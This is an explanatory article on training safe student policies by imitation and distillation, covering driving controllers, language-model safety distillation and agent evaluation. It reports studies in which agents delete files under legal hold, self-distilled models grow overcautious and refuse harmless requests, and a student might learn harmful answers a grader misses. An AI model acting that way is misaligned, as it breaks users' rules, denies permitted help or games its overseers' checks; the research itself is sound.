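The proof also assumes that the safe set in each state is *convex*, which means that any action between two safe ones is safe too. Steering around an obstacle breaks this assumption, because left and right may both be safe while straight ahead is not. The guarantee covers only the training states.

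On the object-pushing task, interleaving led to violations in at most 1 per cent of episodes, with fewer gradient steps than the penalty method.

### The racing results

Cao and Borrelli then trained students to race a simulated car around an L-shaped track. The teacher was a model predictive controller, and DAgger supplied the training states. To project an action, a filter compared 57 candidates. It accepted a candidate if the car could then brake and steer to the centreline without leaving the track over the next 15 steps. In the final tests, each trained network drove without this filter from 120 starting points. An episode counted as a violation if the car left the track or turned more than 90 degrees from the track's direction.

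| Driver | Violating episodes | Mean lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Teacher with the filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered teacher | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ (its best weight) | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Penalty, $\lambda=10$ | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Interleaving, fixed targets | 6.1% | 5.142 s |
| Interleaving, recomputed targets | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

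Interleaving with recomputed targets reduced the share of episodes with violations from 15 to 1 per cent without slowing the car. This was about a sixth of the rate with the best penalty. Students trained only on safe labels, by imitating the perfectly safe filtered teacher, still failed in 6.7 per cent of episodes.

Interleaving also has a weight $\lambda$, which sets the size of the safety steps. Violations occurred in 12.7 per cent of episodes at weights of 1 or less, and in 1.2 per cent at weights of 10 and 100. The engineer therefore only has to make $\lambda$ large enough, whereas the penalty became less safe as its weight rose from 0.1 to 10.

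When the penalty method made as many filter calls as interleaving, 5.7 per cent of episodes still had violations, so extra computation does not explain the gap. The two methods also used different optimisers for the safety term, which may account for part of it.

An engineer can also raise the multiplier while violations persist, as SafeDQN does. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) tunes its multipliers this way. In the racing task, violations occurred in 13 to 16 per cent of episodes with this approach, about as often as with plain imitation.

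### Safer students collected better data

The racing task did not satisfy the conditions of the proof. The filter corrected only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the states in the safety steps, and 88 to 95 per cent of the squared change in the student's actions occurred in states that needed no correction. $\kappa_S$ was therefore about 0.94 or higher, which is too high for the bound to hold.

To find out why the method worked anyway, Cao and Borrelli trained new students by plain imitation on the data that DAgger had collected during an interleaved run. These students had violations in 3.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 30.6 per cent for students trained the same way on data from a plain run. The safety steps had changed which states the early students visited, and imitating the teacher in those states produced a safer driver.

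Most of the benefit therefore came through the training data, even though the method changes the update. An engineer with only a fixed set of recordings may gain much less.

*BarrierFormer* (2026) also uses safety corrections as training targets. An optimiser finds the smallest changes to a basic controller that satisfy a learned safety condition over several future steps, and a network learns to predict these changes. The optimiser doesn't run after deployment.

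### Learning the limit from failed runs

Interleaving needs a filter that already knows which actions are safe. In an earlier study, Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, learned the safe set from recorded runs instead. Their loss for a student that observes $o$ in state $s$ is

$$\big\|\hat\pi(o)-\pi^*(s)\big\|^2-\lambda\log \hat p\big(\hat f(s,\hat\pi(o))\big).$$

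One network, $\hat f$, predicts the next state, and another, $\hat p$, estimates the probability that this state is safe. A state is safe if the car could still complete its task from there without a violation. The penalty is $0.01\lambda$ when the estimated probability is 0.99 and $4.6\lambda$ when it is 0.01.

To train $\hat p$, the researchers label every state from a successful run as safe. Not every state in a failed run is unsafe, so they discard the failed-run states that lie close to states from successful runs and label the rest unsafe.

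In the hardest test, the student raced using only a camera image and its measured velocities. It completed 50 laps in a row within 80 rounds of training, while a student trained with ordinary DAgger never reached 10. The first student's laps averaged 5.665 seconds, compared with 4.805 for the teacher's, partly because it kept a safe distance from the walls. When the student could observe the full state, its lap times averaged about the same as the teacher's and varied less.

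The camera result is less reliable than it looks because every test started from the same position and the researchers stopped training when performance peaked. They report that results varied considerably during training, so the 50 laps reflect the student's best performance.

### When two limits conflict

Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint. Suppose the car must brake at 3 metres per second squared to avoid a pedestrian, but a comfort rule limits braking to 2.5. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) proposes a method that would put avoiding the pedestrian ahead of comfort.

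An *augmented Lagrangian* is a penalty with a memory. In the lorry example, the student minimises

$$\tfrac12(b-1)^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\max\Big(0,\;3-b+\tfrac{\mu}{\gamma}\Big)^2,$$

and after each round the multiplier $\mu$ becomes $\max(0,\,\mu+\gamma(3-b))$. It starts at zero and grows as long as the student brakes too weakly. With $\gamma=1$, the student brakes at 2 after the first round, 2.5 after the second and 2.75 after the third, and it approaches 3 without an ever larger $\gamma$.

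When two limits conflict and their penalties are equal, the method produces a compromise. The car would brake at 2.75, which breaks the comfort rule and still hits the pedestrian. Andrews and colleagues therefore let the comfort penalty shrink relative to the pedestrian penalty. They prove that, for convex problems, the result satisfies the pedestrian rule exactly, breaks the comfort rule as little as that allows, and imitates the teacher as closely as it can within those two constraints. The car in the example then brakes at 3. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so they also ran an experiment.

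The researchers simulated a toy car on an oval track where a pedestrian sometimes steps onto a crossing. The teacher braked at a random strength, sometimes not hard enough. They trained students on 1,000 of the teacher's drives and ran 2,000 test drives.

| Driver | Drives that hit the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 18% |
| Student with the acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Student with both limits at equal priority | 14% |
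| Student with the pedestrian limit first | 0% |

The acceleration limit alone kept the car from braking hard enough, so a badly chosen constraint can make a student more dangerous than its teacher. The comparison leaves out a student with only the pedestrian limit, which might also have avoided every collision, so the benefit of adding the acceleration limit is unclear.

### A student with a constrained planner inside

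All these methods train the student to respect a limit, but a trained network can still propose an unsafe action in a new state. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) builds the limit into the student by keeping most of the teacher's neural network and replacing its output layer with a small planner, a form of model predictive control.

At each step, the network supplies target values, such as a speed, and weights for how closely to follow them. The planner uses these and a model of the car to plan about one second ahead. It has to keep the car within the road edges and outside an ellipse around each of the four nearest vehicles. The car executes the first action of the plan, and the planner then replans. Because the planner is differentiable, the training error can pass back through it to adjust the network. The researchers trained these students with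 DAgger in a driving simulator.

Sometimes no plan satisfies every constraint, so the planner may violate constraints and incur a penalty. This penalty is proportional to the violation rather than to its square, which avoids the bias of the earlier penalty. In the lorry example, any penalty above 2 per unit of missing braking makes 3 the best choice. But the penalty must outweigh the other terms in the planner's objective. In early versions, the network learned such large weights for its targets that the planner often violated the constraints. Hartmann and Naghizadeh solved this by fixing the sum of the weights.

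They tested students of a small and a large teacher on road scenes from CARLA, nuPlan and Waymo. Neither teachers nor students had trained on the Waymo scenes. Each failure figure below is the collision rate plus the rate of leaving the road. The students' figures are averages over nine training runs.

| Driver | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 0.245 | 0.181 | 0.298 |
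| Its plain network student | 0.226 | 0.205 | 0.299 |
| Its constrained student | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.261 |
| Large teacher | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| Its plain network student | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Its constrained student | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.046 |

The constraints helped most where the teacher drove badly or the scenes were new. For the small teacher on CARLA, failures fell from 0.245 to 0.180, but students that had the planner without road or vehicle constraints showed about a third of this improvement. On nuPlan, the constrained student only matched the small teacher. The large teacher's driving needed less correction, and its constrained student improved slightly on nuPlan and more clearly on Waymo. All drivers with networks of the same size reached similar numbers of goals, so the safer students had not simply stopped driving.

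A failure figure of 0.180 is still high for a student with explicit collision constraints, and the short planning horizon may be one reason. A car closing at 15 metres per second needs about 28 metres to lose that speed at the study's maximum braking of 4 metres per second squared, but it travels only 15 metres in the one second that the plan covers. The constraint may therefore affect the plan too late for the car to brake in time. The planner also assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and direction.

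The student has to train with its constraints in place. In a single training run for the large teacher, a student with an unconstrained planner had a failure figure of 0.045 on validation scenes. Adding the constraints only at test time raised the figure to 0.307. The final version, which was trained with the constraints, had a figure of 0.050.

Each training label took 8 to 10 times as much computation as it did for a plain network student, mainly because the planner must solve an optimisation problem at every simulated step. The small student trained in 2.8 to 4.7 hours and its teacher in one hour. The large student trained in 2.0 to 3.3 hours and its teacher in 11.4. The deployed car must also run the planner, so this design doesn't suit an engineer who distils a policy to make it faster.

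### Projecting the student's parameters

It would be safer to restrict the student's parameters to values proved safe in every relevant state. This is usually impractical for a neural network because the set of safe parameters has a complicated shape. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) makes the restriction feasible by using a much simpler student, whose action is a linear function of the state within each of a few regions of the state space.

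The method starts with a student that a verification program has proved safe. It then repeats these steps for each region.

1. Choose a range for every parameter around its current value, and shrink the ranges until the program can prove that all students within them are safe.
2. Take one gradient step towards the teacher's actions.
3. If a parameter has left its range, move it back to the nearest permitted value.

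Suppose the student brakes at $w$ times its closing speed, with $w=0.5$, and the program verifies the range from 0.4 to 0.6. If imitation pushes $w$ down to 0.35, the projection returns it to 0.4. The next check covers a new range around 0.4, which may extend slightly below 0.4. The student can therefore move far from its starting point even though the program verifies only a small range at a time.

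After every projection, the student cannot cause a violation within a fixed number of steps from any starting state that the proof covers. Interleaving does not guarantee this outside the training states. However, the student is very simple, and the proof is only as good as its model of the dynamics. The paper uses the verified student as a backup during reinforcement learning, replacing a neural network's action if that action might take the system outside the region covered by the proof.

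### An explicit rule or a record of violations

Near-miss weighting requires the least knowledge of the system. Most methods that change the update or the student require an explicit constraint, and several require a model of the dynamics.

| Method | Needed for training, besides a teacher | Needed while driving |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss weighting | Recorded near misses, or violations for training a cost critic | Student only |
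| Constraint-aware imitation | Successful and failed runs | Student only |
| Interleaved projection | A filter that finds the nearest safe action | Student only |
| Hierarchical augmented Lagrangian | A formula for each limit and an order of priority | Student only |
| Student with a constrained planner | A vehicle model, road edges and other vehicles' positions | The same information and a solver |
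| Verified parameter region | A model of the dynamics and a verification program | Student only, if it drives alone |

An explicit constraint can distinguish errors in opposite directions. If the teacher brakes at exactly the required 3 metres per second squared, a near-miss weight of 10 penalises a student equally for braking at 2.5 or 3.5. A constraint penalty adds to the loss only at 2.5, which is the dangerous error. The engineer can also use both by weighting the imitation term and adding the constraint penalty to the loss.

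But a written rule covers only the hazards its author thought of. On the icy bend, a filter with a dry-road model would accept an entry speed that makes the car slide off the road, and interleaved training would then leave the student's action unchanged. The six recorded crashes there would show that the speed is dangerous, even if nobody had modelled the ice.

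## Distilling safe behaviour into language models

The rules for a language model are usually written in prose, such as "never delete a file under a legal hold", so a filter can't calculate the closest safe alternative to a harmful answer, as it could for an unsafe braking command. Engineers therefore rely mostly on a teacher that already follows the rules and on the choice of training examples.

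A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. An *agent* is a language model that uses software tools, so its action can also be a whole tool call, such as deleting a file. A rollout is a complete response or session, and a violation is an output that causes harm or breaks the policy.

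### The student writes and the teacher scores

In off-policy distillation, the student trains on responses that the teacher wrote, much as in behaviour cloning. *On-policy distillation* works more like DAgger:

1. Give the student a prompt and let it write a response.
2. At every position, compute the teacher's probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far.
3. Move the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
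4. Return to step 1 with the updated student.

If the student starts to comply with a harmful request, the teacher's probabilities show how to stop partway. The teacher's own responses rarely contain such a recovery, because the teacher would have refused from the start.

The usual loss is the *reverse KL divergence*:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t \sum_v \hat\pi(v \mid s_t)\,\ln\frac{\hat\pi(v \mid s_t)}{\pi^*(v \mid s_t)}\Big],$$

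where $y$ is the student's response, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text before position $t$, and $v$ runs over all possible tokens. The *forward* KL divergence swaps $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ inside the inner sum. The two losses can rank students differently, as these made-up probabilities show:

| | Harmless token A | Harmless token B | Harmful token | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
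| Teacher | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | – | – |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Risky student | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that picks the harmful token one time in five, because that student covers everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL is lower for the student that almost always writes the same harmless token. Reverse KL is therefore attractive for safety, but it does little to preserve variety.

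### Safety that survives later training

Developers often fine-tune a safe model for another task, and even harmless data can undo its safety training. One remedy is safety pretraining, which builds safety into the text a model first learns from. To train SafeLM-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, its developers rewrote moderately unsafe web pages as safe text and turned the most unsafe ones into refusals and educational articles. The model stays safe after fine-tuning but does badly on general tests.

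In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM as the teacher for SmolLM2-1.7B, a student of the same size trained on ordinary text. The student responded to prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and the teacher scored each token. The distillation loss based on these scores made up 70 per cent of the training objective, and imitation of ordinary instruction and safety examples made up the rest.

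The researchers then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a classifier judged the model to have fulfilled, averaged over four test sets.

| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with standard safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
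| Student with standard safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student of an ordinary safety-trained teacher, on-policy | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Student of SafeLM, off-policy | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student of SafeLM, on-policy | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

Before fine-tuning, SafeLM's two students seemed about equally safe. After fine-tuning, the off-policy student fulfilled three times as many harmful requests as the on-policy one, but it had also trained with forward KL, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from who wrote the responses. On-policy training alone was not enough to keep a student safe, since the student of the ordinary teacher lost its safety too.

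The method also worked on larger students from the Llama family. These split text into different tokens, so the researchers had to align matching stretches of text before comparing probabilities. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 11.9 per cent of the time against the distilled student with 8 billion parameters, compared with 16.7 per cent against one with standard safety training.

However, when Shang and colleagues replaced a fifth of the mathematics problems with harmful examples, the distilled SmolLM2 student was no safer than the one with standard training. They also had only one safety-pretrained teacher to test.

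### A teacher that is too cautious

When no safer model is available as a teacher, an engineer can use *self-distillation*. The teacher and student start as the same model, but only the teacher has the safety rules in its prompt. The student learns to behave as if its prompt also contained them.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* that this can make a model safer but much less useful. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that accepts text and images, with a written set of principles called a constitution. The first two columns below give win rates against the original model on the BeaverTails-V test, as judged by language models, so 50 means no change. The last column gives the safety score on VLSBench.

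| Training | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate | VLSBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.6 |
| Plain self-distillation | 64.5 | 25.0 | 99.5 |
| Self-distillation with an added forward-KL term | 50.8 | 45.9 | 68.5 |
| The paper's own method | 77.8 | 81.3 | 98.8 |

After plain self-distillation, the student's answers were shorter and more similar to one another. When asked how trainers prepare elephants for circus acts, the original model described the methods and criticised them, while the student began by declining to help.

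Wen and colleagues trace this collapse to the teacher, which gave short, cautious answers when the constitution was in its prompt. Reverse KL then narrowed the student's answers further. The student's answers shared few words with the constitution, so it was not simply copying the rules. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain restored most of the helpfulness but removed nearly all of the safety gain.

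The researchers also offer a simplified geometric explanation. Let $d$ be the amount by which an answer exceeds the safety limit, $k$ the strength of the safety rules, and $\rho$ the coupling between risk and expressiveness. If the safety rules dominate training, each update changes the two by approximately

$$\Delta_{\text{risk}} = -\frac{k\,d}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{expressiveness}} = \frac{\rho\,k\,d}{1-\rho^2}.$$

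With $\rho = -0.5$, removing one unit of risk also lowers expressiveness by half a unit, even though no rule requires shorter answers. This explanation depends on the model's assumption that $\rho$ is negative.

To fix this, the researchers retrain the teacher before distillation on two kinds of examples, both with the constitution in the prompt. The first kind pairs ordinary questions with the model's own original answers, which teaches it to keep its style when the constitution is present. The second kind uses safe answers from stronger models. The original model rewrites these answers in its own words, and the researchers sample them to match its usual answer lengths.

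Both the mixture and the amount of retraining matter. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, the student scored 72.7, close to the original model's 74.8. Without the model's own answers in the mixture, it scored 64.6. Retraining the teacher for five passes over the data instead of two lowered the student's safety win rate from 77.8 to 55.7.

### Selecting instructions and responses

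A new policy often comes without examples of violations. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong language model to read the policy and write instructions that would break it. It then trains the student by self-distillation, with the policy in the teacher's prompt.

Many of these instructions are useless because the student already handles them safely. The researchers therefore generate one response from the teacher, $y_T$, and one from the student, $y_S$, and score each instruction $x$ by

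$$s(x) = \bar\ell(y_S \mid x) - \bar\ell(y_T \mid x),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the *student* assigns to a response. Training uses only the instructions with the highest scores. Suppose the student's own response averages −0.4. If the teacher's response averages −1.6, the student would hardly ever write it, and the score is 1.2. If it averages −0.5, the policy makes little difference and the score is 0.1.

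This filter works like a near-miss weight that is zero for most examples. It measures how much the student and teacher disagree, so an instruction can score highly just because the policy changes the tone of a harmless answer. The filter may still work here because every candidate is meant to provoke a violation, so a large disagreement often means that the student would comply and the teacher would not.

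The researchers compared the filter with random selection on Qwen2.5-7B, using the same amount of training. The share of adversarial prompts that the student resisted rose from 74.1 to 87.6 per cent on one test and from 72.0 to 84.2 per cent on another. The student's willingness to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous stayed about the same.

The full method reduced average attack success on the same model from 31.5 to 7.0 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on written safe answers reduced it to 8.0 per cent, but the student fully answered only 81.6 per cent of the harmless questions, compared with 88.8 per cent under PolicyAlign and 94.4 per cent before training. Wu and colleagues also report that scores on knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed. These results don't rule out the collapse that Wen and colleagues observed, because a model can answer every harmless question and still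 give shorter, poorer answers.

An engineer can also filter the student's responses. In *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task unrelated to safety, translating English specifications of computer chips into formal statements. A program checked whether each statement was equivalent to a reference, too weak, too strong or wrong. They compared three rules: keep every response with valid syntax, keep only equivalent ones, or keep equivalent ones with a weight of 1 and partly correct ones with a weight of 0.6 or 0.4.

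Strict exclusion worked badly when the student wrote only one response per prompt. Distillation raised its accuracy only from 70.9 to 71.5 per cent, while unfiltered training reached about 78 per cent. At the start, the checker accepted only about a third of responses even when partly correct ones counted, so the strict rule left little to train on. With eight responses per prompt, the strict rule reached 78.5 per cent and the weighted rule 78.8 per cent. The test had only 79 tasks, too few to tell which rule is better at eight responses.

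These figures suggest that an engineer who excludes unsafe responses should sample several per prompt. They do not support partial credit for unsafe behaviour, since an answer that withholds half of a dangerous recipe may still be a violation. Zou and colleagues also divide each response's weight by the total for its prompt, so a partly correct response gets full weight if it is the only one kept.

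### Two files that look alike

The closest counterpart to near-miss training is Paired Decision Distillation, a method for agents that Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*. They studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. For each item, the small model can act on it, skip it or ask the user.

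Suppose the cloud model sends an instruction to delete ten old files. The seventh is under a legal hold, so deleting it is a violation. The third is either an ordinary file or a *look-alike*, a file whose legal hold has been lifted. Deleting the third file is correct in both cases and should not affect the decision whether to delete the seventh.

The look-alike made violations more common in all 13 models tested, although chance could explain the difference in two. In Nemotron-3.5, the worst-affected model, the share of sessions without a violation fell from 94.5 to 47.1 per cent. The models seemed to repeat their earlier action instead of checking the new file. When the researchers edited the history to show the model skipping the look-alike, it became more likely to skip the held file too.

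Giving held files a heavier weight could teach a student to keep every file that mentions a hold. Paired Decision Distillation avoids this shortcut by including both decisions:

1. Build lists that contain a held file and a look-alike, in either order.
2. Make a mirror of each list in which the hold on the same file has been lifted.
3. Let a teacher work through every list, and reject the teacher if it deletes held files too often.
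4. Train the student on the teacher's replies at four points: the look-alike, the held file, one ordinary file and one step where the teacher moves on.

The teacher was Qwen3.8-27B, one of the least affected models. After distillation, all eleven students behaved safely in at least 99.9 per cent of sessions with a look-alike and still deleted the files they were supposed to delete. On two new kinds of task, timesheets and work orders, the method did not reliably remove the effect in two of the students.

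The researchers then removed parts of the method for three students. The figures give the share of sessions without a violation after a look-alike.

| Student | Untrained | Full method | No look-alike in training | Affected teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3% | 100% | 93.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.3% | 100% | 97.7% | 36.5% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 81.8% | 100% | 42.1% | 38.5% |

In the last column, the teacher was Nemotron-3.5, and its students became much less safe than they were without any training. They also violated the rules when no look-alike was present. These students trained only on the teacher's sequence of actions, but students trained on Qwen3.8-27B's actions alone made no violations. The teacher therefore caused the problem, and carefully pairing the cases did not correct it.

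The method checks the teacher as a whole but doesn't remove its individual mistakes from the training data. The researchers generated the files and know which ones are under a hold, so an engineer using a similar generator could also remove those mistakes.

### Correcting an agent before it acts

When an agent is about to make a mistake, another model can step in, as the teacher does in a takeover. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses these interventions to teach a model the habits that its *harness* would otherwise enforce. A harness is the software that supplies an agent's tools, memory and rules.

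A reviewing model checks each response the student proposes before it runs. The reviewer either passes the response or replaces it with the smallest correction that follows a private guide. For example, if the student marks a task as finished too early, the reviewer can substitute code that checks the work. The passed or corrected response then runs, and the session continues from the result. The student later trains on all of these responses, including its own that passed unchanged.

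This raised Qwen3.5-9B's average success rate on spreadsheet work, app use and chemistry from 23.3 to 44.3 per cent. The untrained model reached 41.7 per cent with the specialised harness attached. The researchers also compared sources of training data on the chemistry task, in which the model has to identify the ingredients of a given product.

| Source of the training rollouts | Success during collection | Student's success on 100 test tasks |
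|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 12% |
| The reviewing model working alone | 52.0% | 12% |
| Review without the guide | 44.2% | 11% |
| Review with the correct answers | 98.6% | 15% |
| Review with the guide | 59.4% | 30% |

The reviewer that knew the answers produced almost perfect rollouts, but its student learned little. Its corrections led to the right result without showing a procedure the student could repeat. A safety reviewer with hidden information could cause the same problem by blocking a dangerous file deletion for a reason the student can't discover.

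Ye and colleagues measured task success, not violations, so the benefit for safety is untested. A guide could include safety rules, and the paper describes turning a rule that blocks risky actions into a warning for the reviewer. The training data leave out the rejected proposals, but the researchers suggest pairing each one with its correction and labelling it as the worse of the two. If the rejected action would have broken a safety rule, the pair would record a near miss.

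### Where the comparison with driving fails

A simulator can detect a collision exactly, but another model usually has to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful. Suppose this grader misses 10 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 per cent of a student's answers are harmful, the grader flags 2.9 per cent of all its answers. If training then removes every harmful answer, the grader still flags 2 per cent, so the measured rate falls by less than a third. If the grader also selects the training data, the student may learn to produce the harmful answers that the grader misses.

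Tool calls are easier to judge. Tian and colleagues could detect a forbidden deletion by reading the command, without using a model as a judge, but they still used two language models to check which files the rules protected.

It is also harder to say when the violation happened. A person might ask in separate messages for a colleague's working hours, the car she drives and her usual route home. Each answer may be harmless alone, but together they could help a stalker. In principle the state includes the whole conversation, so a teacher could react to the pattern. But the student learns to do the same only if its training includes such conversations, and Wu and colleagues tested PolicyAlign only on single messages.

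Starting a new conversation removes even that history. Tian and colleagues sent the same forbidden request in ten fresh sessions, each with a look-alike, and the worst-affected model carried it out at least once in about three quarters of cases.

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning moved one of Wen and colleagues' comparison models partway towards refusing everything. It raised the model's safety score on VLGuard, which has both harmful and harmless requests, from 70.4 to 95.1, but reduced its compliance with harmless requests from 95.0 to 51.8 per cent.

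A compliance rate doesn't reveal every such failure. After plain self-distillation, the same model still complied with 96.6 per cent of harmless requests on VLGuard, but judges on the other test found the original model's answers more helpful three times out of four. So an engineer also has to compare the quality of ordinary answers before and after training. For agents, Tian and colleagues accept a student only if it completes ordinary tasks about as often as before and doesn't ask the user for permission noticeably more often.

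## Measuring and proving the safety of the distilled policy

A language model can look safe because it refuses everything. With control policies, the more common problem is that a student earns a high return and agrees with its teacher in almost every state but still crashes.

### How fidelity and return can hide crashes

Suppose an engineer records 500 of the teacher's drives, each with 200 steps and two near misses. That gives 100,000 states, including 1,000 near misses. Student X disagrees with the teacher in 1,000 states on empty roads, while student Y disagrees in all 1,000 near misses, so both have a fidelity of 99 per cent. If each mistake in a near miss has a 30 per cent chance of causing a crash, student Y crashes in 51 per cent of its drives and student X in none.

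Fidelity also doesn't measure when the errors happen. In *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers*, Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues count the steps in a teacher's rollout before the student first chooses a different action. If a student has 99 per cent fidelity and its errors are random, it matches the teacher for an average of about 86 steps of a 200-step drive, and only 13 per cent of drives match to the end. On cart-pole, trees trained with DAgger and VIPER disagreed with the teacher much more often than trees trained by behaviour cloning on the same amount of data, especially in the first 20 steps. The cloned trees aren't necessarily safer, because a student can leave the teacher's path without crashing.

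Return should be a better guide to safety on cart-pole, where the student earns a point for every step until a violation. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VESPA* on six tree policies with an average return of at least 490 out of 500, three of them extracted with VIPER. A verification program could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and its proof for one of them reached only 27 steps. Such a program can raise false alarms, but the researchers also found real episodes that ended in a violation for two of the VIPER trees. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, too few to noticeably affect its average return.

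### What to report

Five measures together give a reasonable picture of a student's safety.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Share of episodes with at least one violation | The basic result |
| Accumulated cost | Total cost per episode, as an average and for the worst 5 per cent of episodes | Long or repeated violations |
| Severity | Size of each violation, such as the impact speed | The difference between a scrape and a serious crash |
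| Margin distribution | Smallest time to collision in each episode | Narrow escapes |
| Near-miss fidelity | Agreement with the teacher in near-miss states only | Whether the errors are in critical states |

The margins are especially useful when there are no crashes to count. If two students each complete 300 drives without a collision, but one comes within a second of a collision in 2 drives and the other in 40, the engineer has good reason to prefer the first.

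To measure near-miss fidelity, the engineer needs a way to find near misses that doesn't depend on the training method. If the cost critic that set the training weights also selects the test states, any hazard it fails to detect will be missing from both the weights and the test. In a simulator, the engineer can avoid this by trying every action from a sample of states and counting the crashes. Near-miss fidelity can help explain a failure rate but can't replace it, because a student's action may differ from the teacher's and be safer.

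The teacher should take the same tests as the student, with the same starting states and traffic. A student that crashes in 2 per cent of drives is an improvement if its teacher crashes in 4 per cent, but not if the teacher never crashes. Both should drive without takeovers or a safety filter, for the reason given earlier.

Safety tests should also measure whether the policy did its job, because a policy can look much better than it is when judged on safety or task success alone. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a failure if the policy either fails its task or exceeds a safety budget. Its tests ran each policy, trained by reinforcement learning, for 10,000 episodes. One policy for a simulated car never failed its task but exceeded the budget in 19.5 per cent of episodes. Another, trained with a limit on cost, exceeded the budget in only 3.7 per cent but failed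 its task in 10.1 per cent.

The cost budget allows a total of 100 per episode, so an engineer who wants to rule out collisions would have to set it to zero.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a student completes 300 independent test drives without a violation. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5 per cent when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01 .$$

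*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives $3/n$ as the approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure. After 300 such trials, the engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

If there are $k$ failures in $n$ episodes, the corresponding limit is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the value of $p$ that solves

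$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05 .$$

| Failures observed | Upper bound, 50 episodes | Upper bound, 300 episodes | Upper bound, 3,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 2.6% | 0.26% |

GS and colleagues accept a policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below 5 per cent. They rejected one policy that failed in 4.6 per cent of episodes because its bound was 5.1 per cent.

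Measuring rare failures requires a very large number of tests. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 drives without a failure. The cart-pole tree failed from 12 of 100 million starts. At that rate, 1,000 test episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of revealing a failure, and an engineer would need about 25 million episodes for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

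The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share equipment, an operator or a continuous run. Suppose the 300 drives use 30 road layouts, ten times each, and the layout determines whether the student crashes. Then there are only 30 independent results, and the bound rises from 1 to 9.5 per cent. The 60,000 steps in those drives are even less independent, so the number of steps is not a valid sample size.

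A bound on the failure rate applies only to the exact student that was tested. Retraining the student, even just with more data, produces a new policy that has not been tested. Changing how often the policy acts can also change its failure rate.

### Comparing the student with its teacher

Small tests often can't show which of two policies is better. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one robot policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. Despite the gap of almost 19 percentage points, there was an 11 per cent probability that the lower-scoring policy was actually better.

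Differences between low failure rates are even harder to detect. An engineer needs about 2,300 independent episodes per policy to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 2 per cent failure rate from a 1 per cent rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

Using the same starting states for both policies can reduce this number. Suppose the teacher crashes in 20 of 1,000 drives and the student in 12. If the two sets of drives are unrelated, equally safe policies would produce a difference at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. But suppose both policies drove from the same 1,000 starting states and both crashed from 10 of them. That leaves 10 states from which only the teacher crashed and 2 from which only the student did. Equally safe policies would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4 per cent of the time.

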